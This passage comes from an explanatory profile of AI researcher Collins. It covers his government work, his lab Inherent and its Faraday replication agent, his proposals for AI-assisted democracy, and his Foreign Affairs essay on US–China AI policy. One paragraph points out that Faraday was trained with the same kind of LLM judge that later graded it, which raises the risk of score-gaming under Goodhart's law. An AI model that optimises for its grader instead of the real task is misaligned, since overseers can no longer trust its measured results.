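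The biggest cultural shock for Collins was secrecy. At DeepMind, people competed to publish at conferences, and even the office layout made it easy to collaborate. In government, he said, "the cooler your work is, the less you can tell people about it", and everyone wanted an office behind ten locked doors. This secrecy helps explain why there is a much fuller record of his work at DeepMind than in government.

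Collins found that officials took some AI risks more seriously than others. They readily understood misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm (a terrorist getting help from a language model, for example), because it resembled threats they already tracked. The national security agencies had spent decades watching for chemical and biological weapons, and after September 11 they had built a large apparatus for following terrorist groups. COVID had also made them more alert to pandemics.

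Misalignment, in which an AI system itself pursues goals that its makers did not intend, was harder to explain. Collins thought an official who heard the field's standard thought experiment, in which an AI kills everyone to make paperclips, would probably not take it very seriously. But he thought officials knew the underlying problem well. He thought Goodhart's law applied wherever one party acts for another, from employees with performance targets to an army that stages a coup. Many officials also worried about specific failures, such as a system that turns out racist against its makers' wishes, without calling them alignment problems.

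He therefore advised technical experts to drop the abstractions and start from what officials already cared about. NSPM-11 is a good example. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it requires military AI to follow the commander's intent and to remain controllable when it drifts. This requirement may have been intended to ensure ordinary reliability, but it is close to what alignment researchers ask for, in words that a general would accept.

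### Inherent

Penguin Random House doesn't name the AI research startup that Collins now runs, but it is almost certainly Inherent, a London laboratory he co-founded. Inherent announced itself in late May 2026 with $50 million in seed funding, according to Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026) reported that Index Ventures and Radical Ventures led the round, with participation from Nvidia's venture arm.

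His co-founders are Edward Hughes, Louis Kirsch and Kaloyan Aleksiev. Hughes was one of his co-authors on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and Hughes and Kirsch later led DeepMind's AI Scientist team. Aleksiev built infrastructure at the AI company Reka. These details come from Radical Ventures' *Inherent*, which also credits Collins with "nearly a decade" at DeepMind. Collins's own figure is five and a half years, so the longer figure can be right only if it includes his time in government.

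The company wants to build AI that makes scientific discoveries, and to use AI to improve its own research organisation as well as its models. This continues the work of Meta-Research with much more capable tools. Index Ventures' *Inherent Designing for Discovery* describes the founders as "obsessed with organizational design" and says they believe that adding AI to old ways of working brings only small gains. Collins made a similar point to Wiblin in 2023, when he said that factories got the most out of electricity only after their owners redesigned them around it.

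Inherent is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its effect on society as well as returns to shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same legal form, although The Next Web calls it unusual for a venture-backed AI laboratory. The form allows a company to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it.

Inherent's first published result, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), introduced an AI agent called Faraday. The team built 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and AI for science. In each task, an agent reads a paper and tries to reproduce one of its figures without seeing the original, with limited time and computing power. Faraday plans the work and hands the programming to a coding agent. Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including in scientific fields that the team had kept out of its training.

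Faraday is a small model, with 27 billion parameters, but it used GPT-5.5 as its coding agent when it beat GPT-5.5 working alone. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-5.5 does better when Faraday directs it, which fits the founders' belief that organisation matters as well as raw ability.

The scoring deserves more caution. A language model graded the replications against a checklist for each task, and Inherent had used a version of the same judge to train Faraday. Unlike its rivals, Faraday had therefore been trained to score well with this kind of judge, which is the Goodhart's law problem Collins had warned managers about. In a human study Inherent ran, however, its judge agreed with human raters more than a simpler judge did. A stronger test would have experts grade the agents' work directly, without knowing which agent produced it.

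Reproducing a known result is also very different from discovering a new one. Inherent argues that replication trains an agent for discovery, because papers leave out the failed attempts and the agent has to work through them again. That is a reasonable bet, but the August results test only replication.

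## What does he argue about AI, democracy and the state?

In 2023, between his two White House jobs, Collins was mainly worried about how citizens could control governments that AI had made more powerful. In 2025, he urged the American government to work far more closely with AI companies so that the country could stay ahead of China, a proposal that should worry anyone who accepts his earlier argument. He made the proposal in *The AI Grand Bargain*, which he wrote for *Foreign Affairs* with Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI.

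### A few bits per ballot

Collins told Wiblin that AI could greatly increase state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It could improve predictions and help governments manage complicated systems that are now beyond them. This could be great or awful, depending on whether the public can steer the result. He suggested comparing the number of decisions a government makes with how much binding guidance its citizens give it. Governments now do far more than they once did, but people vote about as often as they did decades or even centuries ago. He concluded that democratic control had already weakened, and that AI would weaken it further unless somebody deliberately gave citizens more say.

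Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a ballot with two candidates carries at most 1 bit and one with four carries at most 2. A vote carries less when it is predictable. In a safe seat where 90% of people vote for the same one of two parties, the average vote carries only about 0.47 bits.

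Over four years, an American can vote once for president, twice for a House member and once or twice for a senator. With two candidates in each race, those votes carry at most 4 or 5 bits of information. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a one-line complaint about a dangerous junction holds about as much information as fifty years of federal voting. Ranking the candidates would help a little, since four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, which is about 4.6 bits.

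But bits measure how much voters can tell a government, not how much power they have over it. Politicians already learn a lot from polls, letters and protests. Collins replies, in a footnote to one of his essays, that none of this binds them, and that dictators run polls too. That is true, but it also helps defenders of the ballot, because votes do bind politicians. On a view associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, the main purpose of elections is to let people remove a bad government without violence, and one bit is enough for that. The arithmetic shows that voters can't give detailed instructions, but it doesn't show that they have lost control.

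Extinction aside, one of Collins's greatest worries was autocratic lock-in, a lasting shift of power to unaccountable rulers that technology makes hard to reverse. He thought AI might strengthen autocracies relative to democracies. He was "certainly not worried in the medium term" that Britain or the United States would become autocratic, and thought they were more likely to miss chances to improve.

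That now looks too relaxed about the United States. Democracy Journal's *Rethinking State Capacity* cites how quickly the Trump administration imposed an immigration detention camp on an unwilling community, sent troops into cities and increased surveillance. In each case the state acted faster than the public could steer it, which is what concerns Collins, and most of these actions needed no new technology.

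### A government for Mars

Collins likes to imagine that he and about a hundred others are on the first ship to settle Mars and must design a government using all of today's technology. He uses this scenario to distinguish the features of democracy that people want from those they put up with because eighteenth-century states had no better way to count opinions. He developed the idea in *Democracy on Mars*, an unfinished series of Substack essays. The posts on state capacity and philosophical questions are only short previews, so he worked out in much more detail how AI might help citizens than how it might strengthen governments.

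*Democracy on Mars 3* starts with the example of friends planning a trip. A short conversation sorts out everyone's budget, dates and diet far better than a series of ballots. Such conversations stop working with more than a few dozen people, but a language model could talk with millions of voters individually and combine the results.

In the more modest version, the AI is an adviser. For a voter who wants lower taxes and better schools, it would explain where those aims conflict, ask what the voter would give up, and recommend how to vote, much as a doctor helps a patient choose between treatments. Collins thinks this would answer the old complaint that ordinary people know too little to govern themselves. In his view, they know plenty about their own lives but need help turning that knowledge into policy.

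The more radical version has no ballot. Each citizen's AI would bargain with everyone else's and draft the laws, and human legislators might keep only a veto. Collins writes that this would eliminate the power of whoever decides what goes on the ballot. But that power would more likely move to whoever trains the system and chooses how it combines people's wishes.

The security expert Bruce Schneier brought the idea to a wider audience. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, Schneier (2023) credits it to Collins and himself, and compares a ballot to a restaurant menu, which reduces everything a diner might want to a few dozen dishes. He imagined a phone that votes continually on its owner's behalf, based on the owner's views, but called this "still science fiction". *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt in AI Frontiers from his later book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes it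 as "quickly becoming technically feasible".

A reader commenting on Schneier's essay objected that some bottlenecks are useful, because people can't leave their past behind if everyone can see all of it. A secret ballot, for example, deliberately discards the record of who cast each vote. Nobody can prove how they voted, so it is hard to buy their vote or punish them for it. The objection is a serious problem for the proposal, because an AI that votes well for someone needs a detailed record of their political opinions, which an autocrat would want to seize. Collins acknowledges "huge privacy issues" and hopes privacy-enhancing technologies will help, but says they aren't ready for wide use.

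### Would it be democracy?

Collins raised most of the other difficulties himself. One is whether people would trust a system that they can't inspect. Many Americans rejected the 2020 election result, even though anyone can understand that the candidate with the most votes wins. Wiblin pointed out that someone could swap the system for a machine that listens to everybody at great length and then always gives the same answer. Collins replied that people happily board planes without knowing how they work, so trust may depend more on the society than on the technology. The comparison is not very reassuring, because everyone can see when a plane crashes, and the airline suffers for it. If an AI misreads the public's wishes, nobody may notice, and the people running it may benefit.

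Another difficulty would remain even if the system understood everyone perfectly. In this invented example, five citizens score three policies out of 10.

| Policy | The five scores | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 10, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

Policy A is the first choice of three people out of five, so it wins a majority vote. B has the highest average score, and C has the highest minimum score. Even with an exact record of every preference, the system can't determine which policy the people want, because that depends on a moral choice about how to combine their scores. Collins recognises this and says the Martians would have to make that choice deliberately.

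He also told Wiblin that seeing democracy as a way to satisfy preferences is "almost certainly" reductive and inaccurate. In the essays, he adds that democracy should also bring communities together and teach people to respect each other. He therefore wants AI to help citizens talk to one another, as the Habermas Machine tries to do, as well as to the state. *Democracy on Mars 5* asks whether a personal AI should pursue what someone wants today or what is good for them in the long run, and whether children, animals and future generations should have AI representatives too. In the interview, he said he hoped new tools would supplement the old institutions, and compared this to an old building with a modern extension, such as the Reichstag.

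The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly to this kind of work. It argues that research on how AI could improve or replace the institutions that aggregate opinions rests on strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works and fails, and that these lead scholars to neglect other questions. To his credit, Collins states his assumptions, but the criticism still applies to his starting point, that democracy suffers from lost information. Better communication is the obvious cure for that problem, but letting voters express more on a ballot does little if powerful people know what the public wants and ignore it.

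### What he wanted governments to do

In 2023 he proposed that governments consult the public about AI, and said he would worry about leaving it to "even the most competent technocracy". He praised Taiwan's public consultation on how to regulate services like Uber, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs "alignment assemblies" where ordinary people discuss what worries them about AI. Both processes resemble citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot study a question and make recommendations. He thought people have a fairly good sense of which futures they would like but often misjudge which policies lead there, and that a well-run discussion can help.

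He also wanted clear standards and tests for AI systems, with results non-experts could use, perhaps like nutrition labels. He had no strong view on whether governments or independent bodies should set them first. He supported public money for both safety and ethics research, because markets would fund too little of either, and suggested that a citizens' assembly could help decide how to divide it. He expected the country would eventually want to give legal force to the aims of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

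It is easier to divide research money than to settle the deeper disagreement between people worried about existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and people worried about present harms such as discrimination. Collins said that someone very worried about extinction will want a few developers working closely with the government, while someone less worried will want open science, competition and access for small players. He called himself "a bit of a pluralist" and disliked arguments in which a small reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else. He said that many people have believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and that the world would be worse if society had set aside its other values each time.

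That is a good reason to be suspicious of such claims, but it doesn't show that this one is false. Wiblin thought openness should come first if the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000, and extreme caution if it were 1 in 2. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance means 800,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people, so a pluralist still has to say how much openness is worth. Collins didn't offer an answer, but he wanted better evidence and more contact between people who disagree.

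He is also sympathetic to panpsychism, the view that consciousness comes in degrees and that almost everything, perhaps even a rock, has a little of it.

### The grand bargain

Buchanan and Collins argue that private money has taken American AI a long way, but that further progress needs energy, foreign talent and protection from spies, which only the government can provide or make possible. In return, companies would help the military and the intelligence agencies adopt AI and teach officials enough about it to weigh its risks.

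Their main figure on energy is Anthropic's estimate that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI alone by 2028. Right after it, they disclose that Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. They were right to disclose this, but the figure is still a forecast by a company that wants the electricity.

They add that China has installed more than 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in some months, almost double what American AI companies need. This comparison overstates China's lead, because capacity is the most a plant can produce, and much of China's new capacity is solar, while data centres run day and night. If the new plants average 15% of their maximum, 90 gigawatts supplies only 13.5 gigawatts. Four such months would cover the American target, so they are still right that China builds much faster.

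On talent, they cite a Georgetown study that found 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and they criticise President Trump's $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas. On security, they worry most about model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. They want the government to warn companies about hacking attempts and help them vet staff. On the companies' side of the deal, they recall that Britain and France invented the tank but suffered when Germany mastered it first.

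The government would give up more than the companies, since it would provide power, visas and intelligence while most of the companies' safety duties would stay voluntary. Buchanan and Collins do want strict security standards for firms that work with the government on national security, and they say officials would have to consider sweeping regulation if a single user could cause a catastrophe. Their model is the American railways, which private companies mostly built and the government made safer with rules on air brakes and couplings. But Congress didn't require those devices until 1893, decades after the railways had spread and after accidents had killed or maimed thousands of workers, so that history is a better argument for setting safety rules early.

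The bargain gives the public almost no role. In 2023 Collins wanted citizens to have more say as the state grew more capable. The essay's proposals would make the state much more capable, especially its armed forces and intelligence agencies, but they include no citizens' assembly or public consultation, and the essay mentions civil society only in passing. It does defend the guardrails that Biden's national security memorandum set against domestic surveillance and human rights abuses, but these limit what officials may do with AI without giving voters any more influence over it.

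### Did he change his mind about China?

When Wiblin asked whether the United States was in an AI arms race with China, Collins said it was in some ways but not in others. The two countries led the field and both feared falling behind. But private companies did most of the work, Western ones worried more about each other than about Chinese rivals, and American and Chinese researchers collaborated on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. He saw this as a possible basis for working together on safety. By contrast, Buchanan and Collins call keeping the American lead essential to national security and propose no cooperation with China.

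He also seems to have become more impressed by chip controls. In 2023 he said that weaker chips mainly raise a country's electricity bill, and recalled that China had answered an earlier American ban by building a supercomputer with its own chips. In their 2025 essay, he and Buchanan called China's inability to make advanced chips in large quantities its "one devastating disadvantage". They don't consider that, if his earlier point still holds, China's abundant electricity partly makes up for this disadvantage.

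Circumstances explain some of the change. In 2023 Collins warned that Chinese laboratories could catch up quickly, and they later narrowed the gap. He had also spent about two years on the NSC staff under Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who also writes about how Washington can "prevail" in its technological rivalry with Beijing. Buchanan, the essay's first author, served in the same White House, and the essay's emphasis may partly reflect his views.

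But the most likely explanation is the audience. In 2023, Collins advised technical experts to start from officials' own concerns. His example was competition with China, which they could use to win attention for AI safety if they were "willing to cheapen" themselves a little. The essay follows that advice by giving competition with China as a reason for skilled immigration and safety testing, both of which he already favoured. He may not have given up on cooperation, but the essay doesn't mention that he had seen a basis for it.

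### Is it a race?

*The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true technological dominance, and criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues for restraint, which puts diplomacy and trade ahead of hard power. In April 2026, Knight and Singer still argued for cooperation in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*.

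These critics have a point about the goal, because Buchanan and Collins never say how large a lead would be enough or what the United States should do with one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, one speaker notes that even the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips, and suggests that countries should think about which parts of the supply chain give them bargaining power. On that view, allies matter as much as the lead, but Buchanan and Collins say little about them in the essay beyond setting standards together.

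Having the best model may also matter less than having the most widely used one. According to the Atlantic Council, American laboratories still release the most advanced models, but the share of Chinese open-source models in global AI use rose from 1.2% to 30% over 2025. That figure comes from OpenRouter, a service developers use to reach many different models, so it measures a very fast rise among people who choose their models deliberately but leaves out most people who simply open ChatGPT.

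In 2026 the government became more involved in AI, as Buchanan and Collins had predicted, but it relied more on orders than on bargaining. Companies could not refuse, for example, the Commerce Department's export controls on foreign access to an American model. Trump also replaced the Biden memorandum that Buchanan and Collins had wanted him to carry out, and he gave new power over frontier models to the National Security Agency instead of CAISI, whose role they had wanted to strengthen.

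Those controls are in tension with their own reasoning. They had warned American companies against training advanced AI in the Gulf because an unhappy host government could punish Washington "with the flick of a switch". Foreign customers of American AI now have the same reason to worry about Washington, while nobody can switch off a Chinese open model they have already downloaded.
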